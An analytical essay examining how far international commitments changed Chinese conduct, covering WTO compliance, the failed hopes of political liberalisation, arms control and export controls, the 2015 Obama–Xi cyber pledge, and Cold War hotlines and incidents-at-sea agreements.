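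Clinton was more careful about politics. On 8 March, he said that China's joining the WTO "doesn't guarantee that it will choose political reform", though he expected membership to force the choice sooner. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, Clinton (2000) had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. But in the 8 March speech he also claimed that economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand". In *USTR Barshefsky Remarks to Asia Society on China WTO Accession*, his trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, promised a decisive step toward deeper reform within China, which listeners could take to mean economic reform, political reform or both.

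### The rules that China changed

China changed many laws after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). *China and the World Trade Organization* (2018), by China's State Council Information Office, counts 2,300 national laws and rules and 190,000 local ones in the review that followed. China cut its average tariff from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent in 2010, and its duty on imported cars from 100 percent to 25 percent by July 2006. It promised to open 100 of the WTO's 160 categories of services to foreign companies, close to the average of 108 for rich members.

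The document defends the government's record, so its general claim of faithful compliance deserves some suspicion. The tariff figures are more reliable because importers pay the duties and would notice an error. Foreign governments also saw improvements. Japan's trade ministry, METI, reports that many Chinese trade regulations were once unpublished or hard to obtain, and that China has since made considerable efforts to publish them online and in an official gazette.

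WTO membership did not cause all of this. China had already cut its average tariff from more than 40 percent in the early 1990s, partly to prepare for joining. Reformers in Beijing, led by Premier Zhu Rongji, wanted foreign competition to force inefficient state firms to change. Membership gave them a deadline and made the reforms harder to reverse. It also created a group of Chinese experts with a professional interest in the rules. According to Shaffer and Gao, who interviewed officials, China's effort to build expertise in WTO law led to changes in ministries, universities, law firms and businesses.

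Disputes are better evidence of compliance, because in each one another government accused China of breaking a particular rule. The trade-law scholar Weihuan Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, counts 47 complaints against China up to October 2021, covering 34 separate matters. He reports that 27 of the matters had ended, 15 in a settlement and 12 with China changing its measures after litigation. Zhou finds only one major failure to comply, over film imports, and considers China's record better than that of the other leading members in cases that don't concern import duties.

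Some of the changes were in sensitive areas. China considered its state companies' monopoly on importing books, recordings and films essential to censorship. After losing a case brought by the United States, it let other companies import books and recordings. It kept the restrictions on film importers, apparently because the state companies involved resisted, and compensated the United States by letting in more American films.

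China also removed export duties and quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It had defended them as a way to conserve a limited resource. WTO judges ruled that the usual environmental exception did not cover the duties, because China had agreed to give them up when it joined. Many other members are still allowed to charge such duties. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, this time by requiring licences on grounds of national security.

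### Where the rules had less effect

Zhou's figures cover only breaches that another government noticed, could prove and thought worth a case. Two of the 15 settlements have no detailed public account of what China changed. The rulings often suited the Chinese government. For instance, by the time it ended its subsidies for makers of wind-power equipment, the change fitted its industrial plans and did the industry little harm. Zhou concludes that Beijing used the rulings to push through reforms at home while protecting the policies it cared about most.

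A government that eventually complies with every WTO ruling can still gain from breaking a rule for a few years, because the WTO does not make it pay for past violations. China charged 25 percent on car parts imported as kits, instead of the normal 10 percent tariff. Lester and Zhu (2018), in *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It*, record that China repealed the charge by the end of August 2009, seven months after the WTO adopted the ruling. The case took about three and a half years, and by then China had the second-largest car industry in the world. A country that gained $100 million a year from such a charge would keep $350 million despite losing the case.

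China also repeated some breaches. In 2016, a year after China complied with the ruling on rare earths, the United States and the European Union complained about its similar restrictions on other raw materials. When China lost cases about anti-dumping duties, which a country puts on imports it considers unfairly cheap, it usually reopened its investigation and left the duties in place while it did so. Its duties on American chicken lasted from 2010 to 2018.

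China's broadest promises had the least effect. It agreed that state-owned firms would buy and sell "based solely on commercial considerations", and that markets would set prices in every sector. Zhou thinks these clauses give other members ample scope to challenge state intervention, but no government had used them in a dispute. China also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. The United States and the European Union later accused it of doing so, and China passed a law against the practice. It is still hard for outsiders to know what officials tell companies in private. In 2020, according to press reports, Chinese officials informally told state-owned importers to stop buying Australian coal, without issuing any order that Australia could easily challenge.

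In January 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2025) wrote that after 23 years as a WTO member, China still had a state-directed economy that ran counter to WTO principles. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) again lists industrial plans, state-owned enterprises and technology transfer among its concerns. These complaints are largely about China's economic system, and Zhou doubts that China ever promised to replace it. If American negotiators expected China to adopt a full market economy, they did not get a clear commitment that it would.

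China has similar complaints about the United States. Since 2023 its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has published a yearly report on American compliance, in which it accuses Washington of bullying and double standards. Some of the criticism is fair. The United States kept using a method of calculating anti-dumping duties after a series of rulings against it. It also blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, leaving it unable to hear cases after December 2019. When a WTO panel found in September 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules, the United States appealed to the body it had disabled. China later used the same tactic in a case over solar panels. Zhou warns that China will have less reason to obey rulings if other large members avoid them.

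### Politics after 2001

The political change Clinton hoped for did not happen. China remains a one-party state, and in 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (Johnston, 2019) finds essentially no improvement in political and civil rights during the years of engagement, and considerable regression in some areas under Xi Jinping, most obviously the mass internment of Uyghurs. In 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Martin Lee, a leader of the city's democrats whom Clinton had quoted in support of the trade deal, a suspended prison sentence for his part in a protest march.

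The early steps of the theory happened roughly as expected. China grew much richer, private business expanded, and far more people worked outside the state. Johnston cites surveys in which educated young people in cities, and people who worked in joint ventures with foreign companies, were on average more liberal and less nationalistic than other Chinese. This fits the theory, though people with liberal views may be more likely to seek jobs in joint ventures.

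The later steps failed. In the early 2000s the Communist Party opened its membership to private business owners, who could then protect their interests from the inside. Kellee Tsai, in *Capitalism without Democracy* (2007), found from surveys and interviews that few of them were pressing for democracy, and that many solved their problems through informal arrangements with local officials. The internet spread quickly, as Clinton had predicted, and gave citizens new sources of information, but the state learned to filter it and to watch people through it.

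China's course may have depended partly on chance. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) points out that Li Keqiang might have beaten Xi Jinping for the succession in 2007, and argues that domestic events, including a scandal around the ambitious politician Bo Xilai, strengthened the case for a more powerful leader. This weakens the claim that trade made China more authoritarian, but the theory that trade would push a country toward openness whoever was in charge still failed to predict what happened in China.

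### Did engagement fail?

Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on foreign policy in the Obama administration, argued in *The China Reckoning* (2018) that supporters of engagement had expected China to become steadily more open, and that neither diplomacy nor commerce had brought this about. The Japan Times (2019) gives the usual criticism, that engagement made China "richer but not freer". Journalist James Mann had asked years earlier what would happen if China became rich and fully part of the world economy while one party still suppressed all organised opposition, according to Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018).

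Johnston replies that liberalisation was seldom the main aim. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, said in 1997 that political progress was "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said that trade alone was not an adequate human rights policy. Robert Kapp, who led an American business group lobbying for the trade bill, told the Senate in 2000 that the bill would not create a multi-party democracy in Beijing. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China policy from the Nixon to the Clinton years, recalled that the United States almost always wanted to change China's behaviour abroad, whatever the American public may have hoped.

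Johnston would judge the policy by the goals that Clinton listed in 1997, which covered security, trade, arms control, crime and terrorism, the environment and human rights. Johnston argues that by 2019 China supported international rules more than before in every area except human rights. MacroPolo (2019) also studied public sources from the Clinton years and found that engagement had some successes.

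Johnston is persuasive about priorities but somewhat understates what officials expected. In 1997 Clinton compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, said that closed politics could not be a permanent feature of Chinese society. Johnston reads such remarks as predictions of pressure for reform, not promises that the party would give in. That reading is possible, but these officials clearly expected China to become more open politically over time.

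If American officials mainly wanted trade and help with security, the lack of democracy in China doesn't show that their policy failed. But it is still evidence against the theory that trade changes a regime, regardless of who believed that theory.

Nobody can show what China would have done without engagement. Critics imagine that the United States would have started containing China 20 years earlier and be safer now. Johnston describes another possibility, an isolated and heavily armed China that had no stake in world markets and worked harder to undermine American interests. Both outcomes are plausible. A Chinese reply to Campbell and Ratner, in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?*, welcomes their self-criticism but suggests that Americans have always overestimated their power to decide China's course. American policy now has more limited aims. *USTR Releases the President’s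 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* describes the one-year trade deal of October 2025 as a first step toward better managing trade between the two countries.

### Trade and democracy elsewhere

Studies of many countries disagree about whether trade promotes democracy. Simply comparing countries can mislead because democracies may trade more for other reasons. In *The Impact of International Trade on Democracy* (2008), Ernesto López-Córdova and Christopher Meissner tried to avoid this problem by using countries' locations, which affect how much they trade but were not chosen by their rulers. They found that more trade led to more democracy over the long run. In *Economic Globalization and Democracy* (2003), Quan Li and Rafael Reuveny studied 127 countries between 1970 and 1996 and found that openness to trade was associated with less democracy, and foreign direct investment with more. Giacomo Magistretti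 and Marco Tabellini later found that trade with democracies raised a country's democracy score, while trade with autocracies had no effect.

The link between wealth and democracy is also weaker than it looks. *Income and Democracy* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, confirmed that rich countries are more often democratic. But when it compared countries with their own past, those that grew richer were no more likely to become democratic. Some countries probably became both rich and democratic for older historical reasons. Even studies that found a stronger link estimate averages over many countries, so they gave little reason to expect a particular one-party state to change within 20 years.

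### What made the difference

Rivals have also tried putting political promises in writing. In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, the Soviet Union and 34 other states accepted Europe's existing borders, as Moscow wanted, and promised to respect human rights, as Western governments wanted. The text was not legally binding, and no court could enforce it. But Soviet newspapers printed it, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations. Dissidents in Czechoslovakia cited it the next year in their manifesto, Charter 77. Governments jailed many of these people, including Orlov, but the promise gave them an official standard to quote, and Western diplomats raised their cases at follow-up conferences. Historians still disagree about how much this contributed to the end of communist rule. Chinese dissidents tried something similar in 2008, when they reminded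 Beijing in Charter 08 that it had signed a UN covenant on civil and political rights. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, who helped write the charter, to 11 years in prison.

The WTO had much stronger means of enforcement. Governments tend to see a tariff cut as a sacrifice, since each would like to protect its own industries while others stay open, but a breach is easy to detect and answer. A foreign exporter learns of a higher tariff with the next shipment, and the exporter's government can take the case to a panel and ask for permission to retaliate. Informal pressure, such as an official's phone call to a coal importer, is very hard to prove, and China's compliance was weakest where it could use such methods.

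Political reform had none of this support. China had promised no elections or free press when it joined the WTO, so no member could accuse it of a breach, and it kept its access to foreign markets whatever it did at home. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reports that the political scientist John Ikenberry considers the lack of stricter conditions on China's integration the major failure of American strategy.

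President Clinton had already tried setting a condition in 1993, when he tied China's trade status to progress on human rights. He dropped it a year later after seeing little improvement. Restricting trade would have hurt American companies too, which made the threat less believable. The Chinese Communist Party also had much more to lose from political reform than from lower tariffs. It could let private companies import foreign books because its censors still decided which ones people could read.

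## What has changed Chinese security practice before: arms control and cyber theft

China's nuclear weapons mattered to the Communist Party at least as much as censorship did, and no trade panel could rule on them. Yet in the 1990s, China accepted several limits on its weapons and on what it sold abroad, after decades of rejecting such limits.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Premier Zhou Enlai asked the physicist Zhu Guangya, chief organiser of the Chinese bomb project, to draft a response. Zhu's draft, titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", expressed China's old position (Wang, 2019, *Controlled Exchanges*). He pointed out that the two superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed, while China had yet to explode its first bomb.

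China's early concessions were small. It joined treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed that hardly affected its arsenal. In 1986 it promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China did this "at no cost to itself", but Wang reports that Deng Xiaoping had to overrule the people running the weapons programme, so they evidently saw some disadvantage.

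The larger steps came in the next decade. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. It published controls on nuclear exports in 1997 and on missile, chemical and biological exports by 2002. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, consider the test ban especially significant because China had never before joined other countries in a verifiable cap on its own weapons.

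### Copying, shame and conviction

In *Social States*, Johnston attributes much of this change to the effect that attending international meetings had on Chinese diplomats. He distinguishes three processes: mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

Mimicking means that a newcomer copies the other members of a group because it doesn't yet know how to behave. When China took its seat at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, its delegates had to produce working papers and technical positions as other delegations did, and Beijing needed specialists to write them. China gained a staff whose job was arms control without anyone having to change their mind.

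Social influence works through praise and shame. A government may sign something it dislikes because it wants to look responsible or doesn't want to be the last one refusing. Johnston's main evidence comes from the negotiations over the test ban and a protocol restricting landmines. In both, China made concessions when it was isolated, although other countries offered it little in return.

Johnston finds persuasion, meaning a real change of belief, among the Chinese foreign ministry officials who attended the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asian and Pacific states that first met in 1994. At first they suspected that other countries would use it against China, but within a few years some of them were defending such talks in Beijing.

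Rosemary Foot, reviewing the book, stresses that it is about individuals and groups inside institutions rather than whole states. She also notes Johnston's point that people can act as a group expects without sharing its beliefs. This makes the three processes hard to tell apart from outside, as China's first defence white papers show. In August 1995 the ASEAN forum encouraged members to publish defence policy statements, as several already did. China published a paper on arms control three months later, which looks like mimicking. According to Gill and Medeiros, foreign capitals then praised the paper more than Chinese officials had expected, and Chinese diplomats began asking for a fuller one, which looks like social influence. Military officers led the drafting of the second paper in 1998, so perhaps some of them had come to believe in openness, though the paper contained little that China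 had not already published.

The test ban is better evidence, because China had to give something up to sign it. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing during the negotiations. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site, protested. Japan suspended its grants and considered cutting its much larger loans, but did not cut them. China's weapons scientists and military argued that the country was "not technically ready" to stop. The leadership sided with the foreign ministry, which replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake and that a ban would help to restrain the United States and Russia.

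China let its scientists speed up testing before it signed. It carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate, and announced a moratorium within hours of the last one. Its warhead programme may also have been further along than outsiders thought. A congressional committee accused China of stealing American designs and the Chinese government denied it, but both said China had made great progress on small warheads. Concern for its image probably did decide the matter, but by then China had less to give up by signing.

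### What American pressure bought

Foreign disapproval had less effect on arms exports, which earned money and took place in secret. In *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in changing Chinese policy on these exports. This diplomacy relied largely on offers and threats, and China's sales to Iran show how they worked.

In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped easing its controls on technology sales to China because Iran was receiving Chinese Silkworm anti-ship missiles. Beijing would not admit to the sales, even though the Americans had satellite photographs of the missiles on Chinese docks. By March 1988 Beijing had privately promised to stop the sales in return for further easing of the controls. Chinese firms then helped Iran build its own version of the missile.

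The bargaining worked best on nuclear exports. A 1985 agreement would have let American companies sell nuclear technology to China, but before it could take effect, President Clinton had to certify that China was not spreading nuclear weapons. China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. It published its first nuclear export rules in September 1997, and at a summit that October it assured Clinton in writing that it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran. It also cancelled a uranium plant there that could have filled a gap in a weapons programme. Several Chinese officials indicated that their leaders did this mainly to improve relations with Washington, since China could already get reactor technology from Russia, France and Canada.

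This is a strong case on the four checks. The promises came after the demands, senior officials made them in person, and they covered the plant that worried the Americans. China and Iran both said that a separate sale of two power reactors had collapsed over money and technical problems, which may be true but doesn't explain the uranium plant or the written assurance.

The United States got much less on missiles. In 1991 and 1992 China promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It probably dropped plans to sell Iran two types of complete missile as a result. Yet Chinese companies kept selling gyroscopes, machine tools and test equipment, and some of their production technology reportedly went into Iran's longer-range Shahab-3.

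Chinese leaders had never accepted the reasoning behind the missile guidelines. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that they saw the guidelines as a way to preserve a Western and Soviet monopoly on missile sales. This fits the conclusion of *Integrating a rising power into global nonproliferation regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) that American pressure had more effect where China already accepted a norm, had officials able to carry it out and gave it some priority in its foreign policy.

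China had few able officials. In the 1980s, one department of the foreign ministry had a draft of the missile guidelines but did not know that another was negotiating a sale to Saudi Arabia that conflicted with them. Economic reform then created thousands of new trading companies, many of which had probably never heard of the export rules.

Bargaining also taught Beijing to treat some of its promises as conditional on the wider relationship, so that it could withdraw them if Washington behaved badly. Late in 1997 a Chinese official implied that China had kept the option of resuming nuclear exports to Iran. American missile defence, which Medeiros (2001) called one of the central security disputes between the two countries, made China less willing to support arms control in general.

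### Talks between the bomb designers

American and Chinese weapons scientists began talking in 1988. That April, eight Western scholars and about fifty Chinese ones attended a course in Beijing, according to ISODARCO (1988), the Italian-based school that organised it. In May the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who was advising China on a particle collider, met about thirty Chinese scientists for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. He had called the guest list "somewhat frightening" because it included people who built nuclear weapons. Panofsky told them how American scientists had helped persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, and pointed out that the resulting treaty protected China's small arsenal too.

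The Chinese participants in these talks had excellent access to decision-makers. Zhu Guangya, by then a senior defence official, obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. When the two sides met again that October, Zhu stayed away from the sessions, but the Chinese participants reported to him every night and he suggested questions for them to ask. The Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 interrupted the series. In 1991 Zhu led a delegation to California as head of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, and told the Americans that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons.

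Zhu also had Chinese students trained in "arms control physics", and these new specialists soon had work. Zou Yunhua, an officer who attended both meetings in 1988, wrote in 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development" and served on China's delegation during the negotiations. *Test Ban Discussions in Beijing, June 1-4, 1993* (Paine and Norris, 1993) records that Hu Side, a weapons designer from the same meetings, received another group of Americans to discuss an end to testing. By 1997 the foreign ministry had created an arms control department while the rest of the ministry was shrinking.

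It is harder to show that the conversations changed a decision. Richard Garwin, a long-serving member of the American committee, counts China's signature on the test ban among their achievements. Panofsky believed they had helped to talk China out of "peaceful nuclear explosions", which some engineers wanted to use for large construction projects, and so made it easier for China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The timing casts doubt on this claim, because China was still demanding an exception for such explosions in the test-ban negotiations and dropped the demand only after announcing in June 1996 that it would test once more. Gill and Medeiros suspect that the demand served partly to gain time for the weapons programme. He Zuoxiu, one of the Chinese physicists who had argued with Panofsky, did change his mind, but said it was because of the pollution, not anything Panofsky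 told him.

A larger difficulty is that the nuclear weapons complex, which supplied many of the Chinese participants, was also the main source of opposition to signing. By 1986, two years before they met Panofsky, its scientists had foreseen a test ban and persuaded the government to test faster. They did so again in 1992. Better knowledge of American thinking may have helped them judge how much time they had left to test.

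The talks therefore do well on access but poorly on the other checks. Their most solid result is the group of experts they helped train, but American pressure and the number of new negotiations also gave Beijing its own reasons to hire such people. China would probably have signed the test ban without Panofsky, though it might have had fewer people who understood the treaty.

### How far China went, and where it stopped

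China reached different levels of adoption on different norms.

| Norm | Words | Own rules | Practice | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests | Signed in 1996 | Not ratified | No announced test since July 1996 | Monitoring stations, but no on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect |
| No chemical weapons | Signed in 1993 | Ratified in 1997 | Declared its relevant sites | International inspections |
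| Limits on nuclear exports | Promises from 1992 | Regulations in 1997 and 1998 | Cancelled its main projects in Iran | Reports its nuclear exports to an international agency |
| Limits on missile exports | Promises from 1988 | Regulations in 2002 | Fewer complete missiles, continued sales of parts | None |

The United States has not ratified the test ban either. China says it conducts no nuclear explosions at its test site, even very small ones, but the State Department has questioned this since 2020.

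None of these agreements limits the number of Chinese warheads. In the early 1980s China said it would consider joining talks on such limits once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988, when deep cuts had begun to look possible, it was asking for "drastic" ones. The Chinese military has traditionally regarded secrecy about its forces as a form of deterrence, which makes sense for a country with a small arsenal. If an enemy doesn't know how many missiles the country has or where they are, it can't be sure of destroying them all.

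American experts tried to get around this with an unofficial nuclear dialogue, which ran from 2004 to 2019. Senior Chinese figures took part. For a meeting in November 2013, Pacific Forum's *Chinese Participants* (2024) lists Hu Side, a former head of the nuclear weapons laboratories, and several generals, including a deputy director of the defence ministry's foreign affairs office. The American sponsors hoped the dialogue would lead to regular talks between governments, but it never did. The Chinese side could already learn about American policy without agreeing to count anything, so it had little reason to move to more formal talks.

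Chinese and American officials met in November 2023 to discuss arms control, but in July 2024 China ended the talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China had also cut off military contacts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The exchange between the two countries' nuclear laboratories collapsed that same year. President Trump raised "denuclearization" in Beijing in May 2026 and reported a very positive response, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026). The Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

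The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear arsenal roughly tripled, from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s at the end of 2024. In December 2025 it still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700. China never promised to limit the size of its arsenal, so it is not breaking a promise by building more. But three decades of contact with American arms controllers did not lead it to adopt a limit.

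### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, President Obama and President Xi each promised that their government would not use hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help others to do so. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, such as breaking into a foreign defence ministry's systems.

The United States drew this distinction, and it suited American interests. American agencies spied on a huge scale, as Edward Snowden's leaks had shown in 2013, but the US government denied stealing trade secrets for American companies. It was asking China to give up something valuable while offering to give up something it said it didn't do.

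The United States had spent two years increasing the pressure on China to curb commercial cyber theft. In February 2013 a security company published evidence tying years of theft from companies to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers, the first time it had charged a foreign state's personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's security chief, to Washington for several days of talks about two weeks before his own visit.

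Nine months after the pledge, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word and that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years. That figure came from the security company FireEye, whose conclusion was more cautious.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts their monthly intrusions at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their pledge. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten intrusions a month from autumn 2015, so about 60 of the total drop of 65 or more a month had happened by about the time of the pledge.

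FireEye found only 262 intrusions in 40 months, fewer than seven a month, so the monthly figures must include each intrusion in every month it lasted. Part of the decline could therefore come from companies finding and removing old intruders. FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, mostly those of its customers, and may have missed more careful hackers. It also could not always tell commercial theft from military spying, because some stolen material, such as navigation software, has both commercial and military uses.

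### Pressure or reorganisation?

The timing of the decline fits the indictments much better than the pledge. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who oversaw the indictments at the Justice Department, pointed to them when asked about the decline. Carlin had an obvious interest in that explanation, but FireEye also thought the charges and the threat of sanctions had probably influenced Beijing.

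Xi was reorganising China's hackers in the same months. In February 2014 he took charge of a new leading group on internet security. His anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use government computers for private theft. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. A FireEye manager told FCW that merging such a large bureaucracy might have caused an "administrative lull in operations". If this explanation is right, China wanted tighter control over its hackers for its own reasons, and American companies had some relief while the units moved.

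If American pressure was the cause, commercial theft from American companies should have fallen most, while a reorganisation should have disrupted every kind of hacking. The evidence is mixed. One group stopped breaking into American organisations but kept attacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, which suggests concern about the American response. However, FireEye also saw hacking fall across 25 other countries, and another group kept stealing from chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools.

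The pledge itself easily passes two of the four checks, because Xi took part in person and the text contains an American distinction that China had not previously accepted. It fails on timing because the decline began before it, except for a further dip just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. It also fails to rule out the reorganisation as another explanation. Most likely, pressure and the reorganisation together caused most of the decline, and the pledge recorded a change already under way.

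China endorsed the norm and repeated it that autumn in a statement with Britain and at the G20 summit, but it published no new domestic rule to carry it out. It followed the norm only partly, and not for long. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign against technology companies, which it said had continued into 2018. China denied the accusations. The department linked the men to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, rather than to the army, which is roughly what one would expect if the lull had come from moving the work to different people.

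The main weakness was the threatened penalty rather than detection. Private companies could find intruders in American networks without China's permission, whereas inspectors would need permission to enter a missile factory. But a threatened penalty deters only while the other side can still avoid it by behaving well. By the end of 2018 the United States had already put tariffs on about half of its imports from China, partly over the theft of technology in general, and Beijing had little reason to think that better behaviour by its hackers would get the tariffs removed.

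## Hotlines and accident notices between rivals

A crisis line needs no sanctions to enforce it, because neither side has to give up something it wants. Two governments that disagree about almost everything can still agree that the worst outcome is a war neither meant to start. Kennedy (1963) described the new line between Washington and Moscow as a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation".

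The norm is that a state quickly tells its rival about anything the rival might mistake for an attack. This is largely self-protective, since a state that launches a missile by accident badly wants its rival to know the launch was a mistake. It is hard to convince the rival, though, because a state that had really attacked would want to say the same thing.

Suppose a government detects one unexplained missile on radar and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 percent. It expects its rival to send a notice after 90 percent of real accidents and a false one in half of attacks. A notice then lowers its estimate to about 12 percent, while silence raises it to about 56 percent. If the rival sent notices after only half of its accidents, the estimate would stay at 20 percent with or without a notice. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hotline is much more useful when both sides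 use it reliably.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through slow diplomatic channels, and Kennedy's advisers had to interpret contradictory letters from Moscow, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). The strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958. The two governments were already exchanging drafts in the spring of 1962, but the talks stalled until the crisis. They signed an agreement to set up the line in June 1963.

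The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires each government to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it does not require a reply. Each side wrote in its own language. The line carried typed text rather than speech because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or lose their tempers. Technicians tested it every day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

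Neither government has published a full list of when it used the hotline. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count 11 known episodes during the Cold War. The best documented came during the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when President Johnson and Soviet Premier Kosygin exchanged 19 messages in six days.

On 8 June the line worked as its designers had hoped. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson wrote to Kosygin about it before Moscow could misread American movements in the area. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson so. But two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson replied calmly that Israel was about to stop, and the two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Simon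 and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mostly to the Americans' level-headed reaction.

They also point out that speed has a drawback. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to find out, over lunch with an American official, how Washington would respond if Moscow intervened, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time the two met.

The line had also gone unused during the three weeks before the war, when it might have done more good. According to *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War*, there is no evidence that either side ever used it to avert a nuclear disaster. It did help the two leaders understand each other in 1967, but we can't tell whether ordinary diplomacy would have been too slow.

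### Notices of nuclear accidents

Early in the arms talks that produced the 1972 missile treaties, Soviet and American delegates found that they both worried about accidental war. A working group drafted a separate agreement, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of war. Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction. Urgent notices go over the hotline, so the heads of government answer them.

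The agreement also commits each side to maintain its safeguards against unauthorised use and to improve them "as it deems necessary". Neither side may inspect the other's safeguards.

There seems to be no public record of either side sending an accident notice under the agreement. Perhaps no accident was serious enough to require one. But the state that has an accident decides whether the accident creates a risk of war, and it has reason to hide an embarrassing one.

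Routine notices have a clearer record. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, where staff exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report that staff contact each other every two hours to test the line. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centers have proved their worth, though they acknowledge that this is hard to measure.

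### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s Soviet and American warships bumped each other, and aircraft from both sides flew mock attacks on the other's ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks two months before the crash, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs reached an agreement in only two nine-day sessions. The two governments signed it in May 1972.

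The Federation of American Scientists lists the rules. Ships must keep clear of each other and stay out of the other side's formations. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Captains use agreed international signals to show what they are about to do. If something goes wrong, a navy contacts the other side's naval attaché in its own capital, and the two navies meet every year to review the incidents.

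Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, repeats an estimate that incidents at sea fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Middle East war, nearly 150 Soviet and American warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

Participants credit the success of the process to the navies' control of it. Naval officers have a direct interest in preventing collisions, whatever they think of the other country's government. The meetings were also private, so a Soviet admiral could make an admission at one review that he could hardly have made in front of reporters. He said that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and that he would punish the pilot, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

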